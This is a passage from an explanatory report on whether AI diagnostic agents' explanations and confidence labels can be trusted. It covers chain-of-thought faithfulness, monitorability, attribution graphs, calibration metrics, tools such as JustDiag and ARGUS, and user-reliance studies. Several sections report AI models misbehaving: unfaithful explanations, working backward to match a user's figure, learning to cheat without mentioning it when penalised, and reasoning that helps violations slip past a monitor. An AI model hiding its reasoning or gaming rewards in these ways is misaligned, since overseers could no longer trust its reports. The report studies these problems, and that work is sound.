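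Some of this gain could come from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The replacements helped nearly as much: for the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements. The difference was smaller for the other four families, but the models' own explanations always helped more. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. The results support this, but about nine-tenths of the benefit seems not to depend on such knowledge.

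In 5 to 15 percent of the test cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five predictors into a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

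Gains were smallest on these moral dilemmas (6.0 percent) and largest on a diabetes dataset (42.8 percent). Every question had only two possible answers and a short list of facts. Predicting an agent's next diagnosis is harder because an incident has many possible causes. Mayne and colleagues leave free-text answers as an open problem.

### Why these results do not contradict each other

The tests measure different properties of an explanation.

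| Test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Plant a cue | The text reports an influence that the researchers know about |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The model needed the text to reach this answer |
| Swap in reasoning written with the cue | Part of the cue's effect passed through the text |
| Predict answers to similar cases | The text tells a reader something about how the model decides |

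Suppose an agent usually blames a table when its dates have slipped, and gives the dates as its reason. In one incident, a remark by the on-call lead decides its answer, but the agent again cites only the dates. That explanation fails the hint test, although the agent's explanations still help an operator predict its behaviour across many incidents. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues more generally that no single measure is enough for every task, and that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model decided.

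The averages are also consistent with both views. A gain of 36.5 percent means that nearly two-thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently cannot be predicted perfectly. But when Mayne and colleagues measured this inconsistency in two models, it accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

### Whether visible reasoning is becoming less informative

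Developers read chains of thought mainly to catch misbehaviour. The text only has to reveal that misbehaviour, a property researchers call *monitorability*, and does not have to be a full account of the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the step from computation to text and the step from text to monitor as separate, each with its own limits.

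OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for monitoring than looking only at its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI was already concerned that changes in training might make reasoning harder to monitor.

OpenAI's later work gives more grounds for that concern. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, tracks how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning text contains. Models that are better at predicting ordinary text before any further training can do more without written reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control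 over the reasoning text, as can training on text that other models wrote.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that could skip the written reasoning may still write it out, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through that reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), writing for the UK AI Security Institute, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that oversight of AI agents depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

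OpenAI's earlier and later findings are compatible. For a given model, more written reasoning can reveal more, but each new generation needs to write less of it. An operator who upgrades to a stronger model may therefore get better diagnoses with explanations that include less of the reasoning behind them.

### Training models to explain themselves

Rewarding correct answers does not reliably produce faithful explanations. Chen and colleagues found that this training made models mention cues only modestly more often, and the improvement soon levelled off. Mayne and colleagues examined successive versions of one open model, Olmo 3, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages of training.

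In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin and colleagues first trained a model on examples in which the reasoning admits the influence of a cue. They then rewarded the model for following cues to wrong answers, to see whether it would keep admitting their influence. It followed a cue without saying so in 6 percent of responses, compared with 88 percent for a model that had skipped the first stage. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the cues in the final test closely resembled those in training. A model could learn to mention cues such as professors and answer keys but still leave out an influence that was not covered in training, such as an outdated ticket.

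Plunkett, Morris and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by giving models preferences that were known exactly. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, using a secret weight for each quality, such as quietness or natural light. The model could then report these weights fairly accurately, although it had been trained only on choices. Further training on correct reports made it more accurate, including about decisions that this training had not covered. These preferences were simple formulas installed by training, and it is not clear that the same skill would extend to how a model weighs a log entry against a runbook.

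In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI trained a model to give its answer and then write a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on honesty, so admitting a shortcut does not reduce the model's reward for the answer. Such a report is closer to an admission of rule-breaking than to an account of how the model reached a diagnosis, but an operator could use one that included "I did not check the payments table".

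Training can also make a model's explanations less reliable. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A company that trains its own model to produce tidy explanations could have the same problem.

### Tracing the computation with attribution graphs

All of these tests treat the model as a black box or use its own words. An *attribution graph* is a map of the internal steps that led from a prompt to an answer. Researchers at Anthropic described the method in 2025, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works roughly as follows:

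1. **Build a readable stand-in.** The researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, which they call features, are mostly inactive at any moment, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as "numbers ending in 9". These are internal features, unlike the inputs that methods such as SHAP score.
2. **Run the prompt.** They record which features are active, and add an error term wherever the stand-in fails to match the real model.
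3. **Measure the links.** For each active feature, they calculate how much it contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. **Simplify the map.** Software removes the weak links, and a person groups and labels the features that remain.
5. **Test it on the real model.** The researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features and check that the answer changes as the map predicts.

They used this to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together the two routes gave 95.

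When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The traced computation contained none of these steps. The model had presumably learned the school method from descriptions written by people, and learned its own method separately by practising on sums. Its answer was correct, but its explanation was plausible and unfaithful. The explanation was still a good way to check the answer, because anyone who follows the stated steps will get 95.

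The method can also reveal a misleading chain of thought. In another example, the user asked for the result of a calculation too hard for the model to do unaided, and said they had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and arrived at 4. The graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's figure, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4. This gives the hint test some support, because researchers could see the cue's influence inside the model.

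Attribution graphs have serious limits:

- **Coverage.** Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph showed part of the mechanism. The published examples are successes.
- **Accuracy.** The stand-in is an approximation. When used alone, it chose the same next piece of text as the real model only about half the time.
- **Attention.** The method takes as given which earlier words the model attended to at each point. It cannot explain why the model picked one line of a log over another, which is often what an operator would like to know.
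- **Effort.** A researcher needed hours to interpret a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. An incident investigation may run to many thousands.
- **Access.** The method requires the model's weights, which operators often do not have. Anthropic has released tools that work on some small open-weight models.

A provider might still use the method to study a fault that keeps recurring.

### Taking checkable claims from an explanation

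An operator can use an explanation as a list of things to check, without trusting it. Suppose the agent writes, "I compared the dates in the exchange-rate table with the payments and found that the rates were a day behind. I ruled out the dashboard query because nobody has changed it this month. I gave little weight to the ticket's claim that the query is at fault." The operator can break this into separate claims.

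| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The rates are a day behind | Read the dates in the table |
| Nobody has changed the dashboard query this month | Read the query's change history |
| The agent compared the dates | Look in the record of queries for one that read both tables |
| The agent gave little weight to the ticket | Remove the ticket and its copies, then rerun the investigation several times |

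The top two claims are about the live system and are worth checking first. The operator also has to judge whether they are enough to support the diagnosis. An unchanged query could have contained an error for months, so the operator would have to run it against known figures to rule one out.

The claim about comparing dates is worth checking if the record is already open. If the agent never read the table, the explanation is false and the operator should trust the rest of the text less. The claim about the ticket takes the most work to test and can usually wait until after the incident.

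A team can also use the method of Mayne and colleagues to test the explanation. According to that explanation, the agent identified the table as the cause because of its dates. The team can correct the dates in a copy of the system and run the agent on it repeatedly. If the agent still identifies the table as the cause, either the dates were not the real reason or the agent is ignoring the data.

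Giving the agent's reasoning to a second model does not replace these checks. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of an earlier model's violations. It missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. The published account does not give the number of records or explain the difference, but the reasoning may have made the violations look justified. A team that uses a second model could have it judge the queries and results before showing it the explanation.

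## Confidence labels, rival hypotheses and unresolved cases

An operator who has checked the main claims in an explanation may still not know how likely the diagnosis is to be right. Some tools attach a confidence label to help. A few also list rival causes or leave a case open when the evidence does not settle it.

### Measuring whether confidence matches results

One incident cannot show whether a label of 80 percent is calibrated, so researchers compare labels with outcomes over many. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts diagnoses into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

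ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the total number of diagnoses, n_b is the number in group *b*, acc_b is the share of that group that was correct, and conf_b is its average confidence. A perfect score is 0. Suppose a tool has made ten diagnoses.

| Confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 | 4 | 80 percent | 0.1 |
| 60 percent | 5 | 1 | 20 percent | 0.4 |

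ECE = (5/10 × 0.1) + (5/10 × 0.4) = 0.25

The labels are too high by 25 percentage points on average. But a low ECE does not make a label useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant label equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. Half of these ten diagnoses were correct, so a tool that labelled them all 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but its labels would not help the operator decide which diagnoses to trust. The table's labels are badly calibrated but more helpful, because the diagnoses marked 90 percent were right four times as often as the others.

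Researchers measure this ranking ability with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a higher label than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The labels in the table score 0.80 and the constant label scores 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

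ECE also depends on the choice of groups, because overconfident and underconfident diagnoses can cancel out within a group. Small samples are a bigger problem for a team that wants to check its own tool. Even if a label of 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, a sample of 20 diagnoses with that label will include anywhere from 13 to 19 correct ones about 95 percent of the time.

### Asking the model for a figure

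The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements closest to operations work. Coding agents attempted 100 difficult software tasks, and a second agent built on the same model then read each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct | AUROC |
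|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated good patches from bad ones. Newer models have replaced all three.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) across all the tasks from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a reviewer without this prompt gave an 85 percent chance of being correct to a failed patch that added a field to a search. A reviewer with the prompt noticed that later code would drop the field from the results, and gave the patch 25 percent.

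For GPT, however, the prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower ECE, 0.01, by rescaling GPT's original estimates to fit the results. But rescaling does not change how the estimates rank the patches, and with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the rescaled estimates were probably close to 35 percent, which is nearly the same as the constant label.

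A newer model was better at ranking problems by its chance of solving them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7 percent and settled 10.3 percent. The AUROC of its forecasts was 0.714. It settled three of the eight conjectures to which it gave 80 to 89 percent, and two of the 42 to which it gave less than 60 percent. There were only nine successes, and research mathematics is very different from incident response. Still, the result is some reason to use a model's confidence figures to decide which of several diagnoses to check first, though not to treat them as the actual chance that each diagnosis is right.

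Models do better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two each had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent. Such a score does not by itself show poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always states 50 percent would score 0.25. But no calibrated model should score much above 0.25, so the 0.367 of the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, indicates serious overconfidence. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so an upgrade does not guarantee better labels.

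The confidence figure also depends on how the software prompts the model for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should treat confidence as a measurement of the model under a particular procedure. A team that changes its prompt should therefore check the labels again.

### Agreement between repeated runs

A tool can also run the agent several times and report how often it reaches the same diagnosis, on the assumption that an unsure model will give scattered answers. This method fails when every run makes the same mistake. In the revenue case, five runs might all retrieve the planted ticket and blame the dashboard query, and the tool would report 100 percent agreement.

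Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 runs per question. Agreement between runs predicted correctness only weakly. GPT-4.1, an old model, reached at least 80 percent agreement on 77 percent of the science questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 48 percent of those.

Unlike most current models, GPT-4.1 does not write out long reasoning before it answers, and reasoning may make agreement among a model's repeated answers less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can run with its reasoning switched on or off. The study measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's rate was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51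 with it, and the rate rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also reduced the total number of errors, but when a reasoning model is wrong, its repeated answers are less likely to reveal the mistake by disagreeing.

This may explain why studies differ on whether it is better to ask the model for its confidence or to count how often its answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was the better signal at up to eight runs and that, outside mathematics, averaging it over about five runs gave most of the possible improvement. Ding's small comparison, on 50 questions with a model that does not reason at length, found agreement slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

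Agreement between models is not much safer to rely on. Before any coding began, the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on only 44 percent of the tasks, and 38 percent of those shared predictions were right.

Agreement is harder to measure between diagnoses than between multiple-choice answers, because software has to determine whether "stale exchange rates" and "currency conversion error" are the same answer. A loose matching rule will inflate the agreement.

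### PACE-LM: a separate estimator

A third approach uses one system to make the diagnosis and another to estimate confidence in it. In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), most of them at Microsoft, built an early version for cloud incidents. The estimator receives only the incident description and the proposed cause, so it works even if the diagnosing model is a black box.

1. **Find similar incidents.** Software searches about 98,000 past incidents and retrieves the closest ones with their true causes, about 15 on average.
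2. **Rate the history.** GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents contain enough evidence to judge the new one, then answers yes or no several times for each analysis. The share of yes answers is the first score.
3. **Rate the proposed cause.** GPT-4 writes further analyses of whether the cause is true, supported by the history and specific enough to help. It then gives numerical ratings, and their average is the second score.
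4. **Convert the scores to a confidence level.** The researchers use 2,000 incidents with known outcomes to find the conversion that gives the lowest ECE.

The rating of the history matters because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes when it had little evidence. If two proposed causes both get a high rating, but one resembles a dozen past incidents and the other resembles none, the conversion can give the second a much lower confidence.

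The researchers tested the method on 3,000 other incidents. Five versions of older models proposed the causes and were right 22 to 43 percent of the time.

| Version of the estimator | ECE across the five versions |
|---|---|
| Both scores, with fitted conversion | 0.053 to 0.084 |
| Both scores, without fitting | 0.112 to 0.176 |
| Rating of the cause only, with fitting | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| Rating of the cause only, without fitting | 0.261 to 0.459 |

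Both parts of the method clearly helped. A human check suggests that the confidence labels do not all sit near the average, which a low ECE alone cannot rule out. For the best diagnostic model, raters judged 86 percent of the causes in the 80 to 100 percent confidence group to be clearly similar to the true cause, about twice the model's overall accuracy. The two figures are not quite comparable, because in the main test GPT-4 decided which causes counted as correct, with a threshold the researchers had set using human judgements.

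The method needs a large archive of solved incidents, which few companies have, and probably helps least with a new kind of fault. A team would also have to repeat the fitting after changing the diagnostic model.

More recent estimators use the model's internal values. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used these values, taken as the model worked, to predict whether agents would complete command-line, database and Python tasks. Their method beat those based on the text and its probabilities, and needed no extra runs. But operators of closed models cannot use it, and the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

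### ARGUS: a label computed from the record

ARGUS, the diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes, assigns confidence by a fixed rule and does not estimate a probability. An early prototype asked the model for a confidence score, but the scores were uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario, so Senja and colleagues replaced them with the rule. It uses two numbers. The first is the share of the agent's tool calls that succeeded. The second is how many of three further kinds of source contributed to the prompt: runbooks, similar past incidents and background notes.

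| Tool calls that succeeded | No other source | One other source | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Under 60 percent | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60 percent or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

Two of the ten injected faults show how the rule works.

| | High error rate | Node not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls | 20 of 20 (100 percent) | 7 of 11 (64 percent) |
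| Other kinds of source | 3 | 3 |
| Label | Very High | High |
| Rating of the diagnosis | Partly correct | Fully correct |
| Rating of the evidence | Partly sufficient | Partly sufficient |

The weaker diagnosis got the higher label. Applied to all ten faults, the rule labels seven diagnoses Very High and three High. Both diagnoses that the raters marked down were labelled Very High, and all three labelled High were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to conclude that higher labels go with worse diagnoses, but they give no sign that the label identifies the better ones.

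A successful tool call can return nothing relevant, and the model can misread the result. A failed call lowers the confidence label even if the agent did not need the data. A system that the agent has no tool to reach does not affect the label, and an outdated runbook raises it as much as a current one.

The six engineers who saw the reports disagreed about the label. Two found it a useful sign of how complete the evidence was. Three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful, and the paper does not give the sixth engineer's view. One warned that if a high label appears too early, "we guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested letting gaps in the evidence lower the label but letting nothing raise it above what the evidence supports.

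Senja and colleagues attribute the split to how readers interpreted the label. The label rates how well the agent gathered evidence, but the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. Different wording might remove some of the confusion. "Evidence gathered: 7 of 11 queries succeeded" gives an operator the same information as "High" and is harder to mistake for a probability.

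### JustDiag: scoring rival hypotheses

A label also leaves out what else might have caused the incident. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks several possible causes and records the case for and against each. A coordinating agent proposes the causes, and expert agents for areas such as storage and networks investigate them. The record contains five kinds of object, shown here with examples from the revenue case.

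| Object | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An observation and where it came from | Today's rows in the exchange-rate table hold yesterday's rates |
| Finding | A statement based on one or more pieces of evidence | The rates are a day behind the payments |
| Hypothesis | A possible cause of the incident | Slipped dates made the revenue figure wrong |
| Claim | A part of a hypothesis that an agent can check, with a priority | Correct rates would bring the total to $127 million |
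| Assessment | A verdict on a claim (supports, contradicts or insufficient), with a confidence and a reason | Insufficient: no agent has rerun the calculation |

Code ranks the hypotheses by subtracting contradiction from support:

Score of a hypothesis = Σ (support − contradiction), over all its claims

Each assessment counts toward the score as its confidence multiplied by 1.5 for a high-priority claim, 1 for medium and 0.75 for low. A verdict of "insufficient" stays on the record but does not change the score. Here are invented assessments for two rival hypotheses.

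| Hypothesis | Claim | Priority | Verdict and confidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipped exchange rates | The rates are a day behind the payments | High | Supports, 0.9 | +1.35 |
| Slipped exchange rates | Correct rates give $127 million | High | Insufficient, 0.8 | 0 |
| Faulty dashboard query | The query changed this month | Medium | Contradicts, 0.9 | −0.90 |
| Faulty dashboard query | The query is at fault, according to a ticket | Low | Supports, 0.8 | +0.60 |

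The exchange rates score 1.35 and the dashboard query scores −0.30. The ranking is clear, but nobody has confirmed that the slipped rates account for the whole $3 million gap. JustDiag can therefore end an investigation in one of four states:

- **Resolved:** the best hypothesis has strong support, agents have assessed enough of its claims, and no important conflict or distinguishing check remains.
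- **Provisionally resolved:** one hypothesis is clearly ahead, with minor doubts.
- **Need more evidence:** the case is not ready to close, and useful checks are still available.
- **Stalled:** the case is not ready to close, and further checks seem unlikely to settle it.

The revenue case needs more evidence. If an agent reruns the calculation with the correct rates, gets $127 million and assesses the claim as supported with confidence 0.9, the hypothesis gains another 1.35 points. Its score then rises to 2.70, and the case can close as resolved.

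Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not a probability. It also grows with the number of assessments, so operators cannot compare scores between incidents. In one published case, the leading hypothesis scored 67.27. A single assessment adds at most 1.5 points, so reaching that score took at least 45 supporting assessments, spread over only four claims. Many of those assessments may have rested on the same evidence.

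### Results on 66 incidents

Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents at a large data centre and compared it with a version that lacked the record of hypotheses and claims.

| | JustDiag | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score (out of 100) | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Process score (out of 100) | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Cases completed | 62 of 66 | 65 of 66 |
| Average time | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |
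| Tokens (pieces of text processed) | 218,000 | 154,000 |

The improvement took about 45 percent more time and 41 percent more tokens. An extra two minutes and 20 seconds is probably acceptable for a puzzling fault, but less so when customers cannot place orders.

A language model, GPT-5.4, judged each final report against an account written by the site's engineers. Bi and colleagues call these accounts "silver" references because they may be incomplete or mistaken. Correctness makes up 40 percent of the outcome score, and the rest covers evidence, causal logic and usefulness, so the score does not measure how often the diagnosis was right. The judge could also give partial credit to a wrong diagnosis if the report kept a well-supported alternative, which favours JustDiag because it is designed to keep alternatives. The process score favours JustDiag even more, since it rewards the handling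 of alternatives, contradictions and uncertainty that JustDiag's record is designed to show.

A smaller test on ten incidents casts some doubt on whether rival hypotheses improve accuracy. Removing the competition between them slightly raised the outcome score, from 53.6 to 55.8. Removing the links to evidence lowered the outcome score to 49.1 and the process score from 53.8 to 35.4. In a separate comparison, considering four hypotheses took more than twice as long as two, and the outcome score was lower (53.2 against 63.6). With so few incidents, these differences could easily be due to chance. The rivals may still help an operator who wants to challenge the diagnosis, but Bi and colleagues did not test the reports on operators.

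### When a tool leaves a case open

In the tests by Kwok and colleagues, agents that had enough steps to investigate gave an answer in at least 96 percent of cases, but they often named the wrong cause. A tool that can leave a case open should therefore spare operators some wrong diagnoses, provided the cases it leaves open are those it would otherwise misdiagnose.

In one case that JustDiag labelled "stalled", a server had a surge of connections, heavy load and slow storage. The version without the record marked the case resolved and gave the disk as the cause. JustDiag's leading explanation was the connection surge, which matched the engineers' account, but it kept storage and memory faults as alternatives and recommended a further check. That report would have given an operator a reason not to start by replacing the disk. The "stalled" label is a little confusing, however, because a case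 with a useful check still to run seems to fit "need more evidence" better.

In another published case, JustDiag marked the incident as resolved with no important conflicts, and attributed it to heavy writing to disk. The engineers attributed it to a burst of network traffic that exhausted the server, with disk activity as a likely side effect. The engineers could be wrong, but an operator should not treat "resolved" as proof that the diagnosis is correct.

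The results do not establish Bi and colleagues' claim that JustDiag leaves cases open in a "calibrated" way. JustDiag stalled on only three incidents, and the published end states account for only 65 of the 66 incidents. To test calibration, researchers would need many more open cases, and would have to check whether the system's leading hypothesis was wrong more often in open cases than in closed ones.

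### Whether the record explains the model

JustDiag's record explains one step exactly, the conversion of assessments into scores. Code does this conversion, so an operator can redo the arithmetic and see which verdicts put a hypothesis ahead. If the ticket in the revenue case turns out to be worthless, the operator can remove its 0.60 points.

The record shows that an agent gave a claim the verdict "supports" with a confidence of 0.9, but it does not explain the steps the language model carried out. The written reason is another post-hoc explanation and may not be faithful to those steps. The record also cannot show why the coordinating agent proposed these two hypotheses and not a third.

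The record mostly organises supporting evidence about the incident. An operator can use it to find the observation behind each claim, check that observation in the live system and run whatever test would separate the leading causes. But a thorough record doesn't show that the agent considered every likely cause. JustDiag worked from server metrics and could miss a faulty software release that left no trace in them, in which case every hypothesis on the list might be wrong. Before reading the scores, an operator should ask what is missing from the list, starting with recent changes that the agent had no data on.

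## How people use explanations and evidence when they decide

An operator may still accept a wrong diagnosis when a tool shows its queries, sources, reasons and confidence. Researchers study this by giving people answers from an AI system, some of them wrong, and varying what appears beside each answer. A useful display leads people to accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but some displays lead them to accept more of both.

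### Explanations and links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Of ChatGPT's first responses in 48 cases, 34 were correct and 13 were wrong. People accepted 33 of the correct responses and nine of the wrong ones. They were about as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones.

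The participants then repeated the tasks with prompts such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong". They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19. Opening a source helped more. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in seven of these they had checked a source. One participant, asked how many grains of rice would sit on the last square of a Go board, learned only from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

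Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their plan of analysis before collecting data. They asked 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered it correctly. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question, correctly half the time, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once. The explanations gave reasons for the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it. Participants could open the links but had to agree not to search the web themselves.

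| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Agreeing with Theta when it was right meant answering correctly, so the column for right answers also measures accuracy. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but people given sources still accepted over two-thirds of the wrong answers.

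Whether people decide better with sources alone or with sources and an explanation depends partly on how often the tool is right. With a tool that is right half the time, as Theta was, people get 52.6 percent of answers correct with sources alone and 51.5 percent with both. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90 percent of the time, the figures would be 69.2 and 74.2 percent, because people who also saw an explanation would reject good advice less often. They would do equally well with either display if the tool was right about 57 percent of the time. These figures count rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice as equally serious mistakes, but an operator who rejects a correct diagnosis may lose ten minutes, while one who accepts the outdated runbook's seven-day figure loses most of a weekend's orders.

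Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28 percent when it included one.

Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which revealed the error. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but put the country's population at around 213 million out of some 430 million, or about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

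### Why sources helped when few people opened them

People opened a link in 26 percent of the cases where they had the option, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Those who opened a link took about twice as long and did better. When Theta was wrong, they were correct 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who left the links closed and 19.5 percent for people who had no links.

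If everyone would have scored 19.5 percent without links, then links raised the average by about 8 points. A little over half of that gain came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link, and the rest came from cases in which no one did. This split is rough because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

It is less clear why unopened links would help. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking. The times only weakly support this, since people who left the links closed took 1.08 minutes per question, compared with about 1.02 for people without links.

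All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues expect that broken or irrelevant links would not help and might do harm by making an answer look better supported. Their results give some reason for this worry, since adding links when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

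Tools for operators may cite worse sources than those in the study by Kim and colleagues. The audit by Onweller and colleagues found that working links often lead to pages that do not support the claim. To an operator who does not open them, these links look as reassuring as links to pages that do support it. The benefit that Kim and colleagues measured is therefore probably close to the most that links can offer in this kind of task.

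### Evidence one click away

Links take people to another site, where they have to find the relevant passage. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen. Their 208 participants judged eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. Participants could click to reveal each of the two short documents the system had used.

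One group of participants saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and score restated in a sentence. Each person had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the system's verdict or do more research. In a pilot, the researchers had instead asked whether the claim was true, but people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

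| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

People said they used the evidence in 67.8 percent of decisions overall, more than anything else on the screen. Explanations came next at 51.8 percent. Only three people opened no evidence. This is far more checking than Kim and colleagues saw. Easier access to the evidence is a likely reason, but the explanations also referred to the documents, and people may take fact-checking more seriously than trivia.

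Explanations led people to open less of the evidence but made no measurable difference to what they decided. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, or in their confidence or trust. All three groups made good decisions, meaning they used a right verdict or declined a wrong one, 68 to 70 percent of the time. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. Overreliance was lowest in the group that received them, but the study was too small to detect less than medium-sized effects, so a gap of a few points could be chance.

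The certainty score did influence people. They used the verdict in 62.6 percent of cases when the score was above 50 percent and 46.5 percent when it was below, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that verdicts with high and low scores were right equally often.

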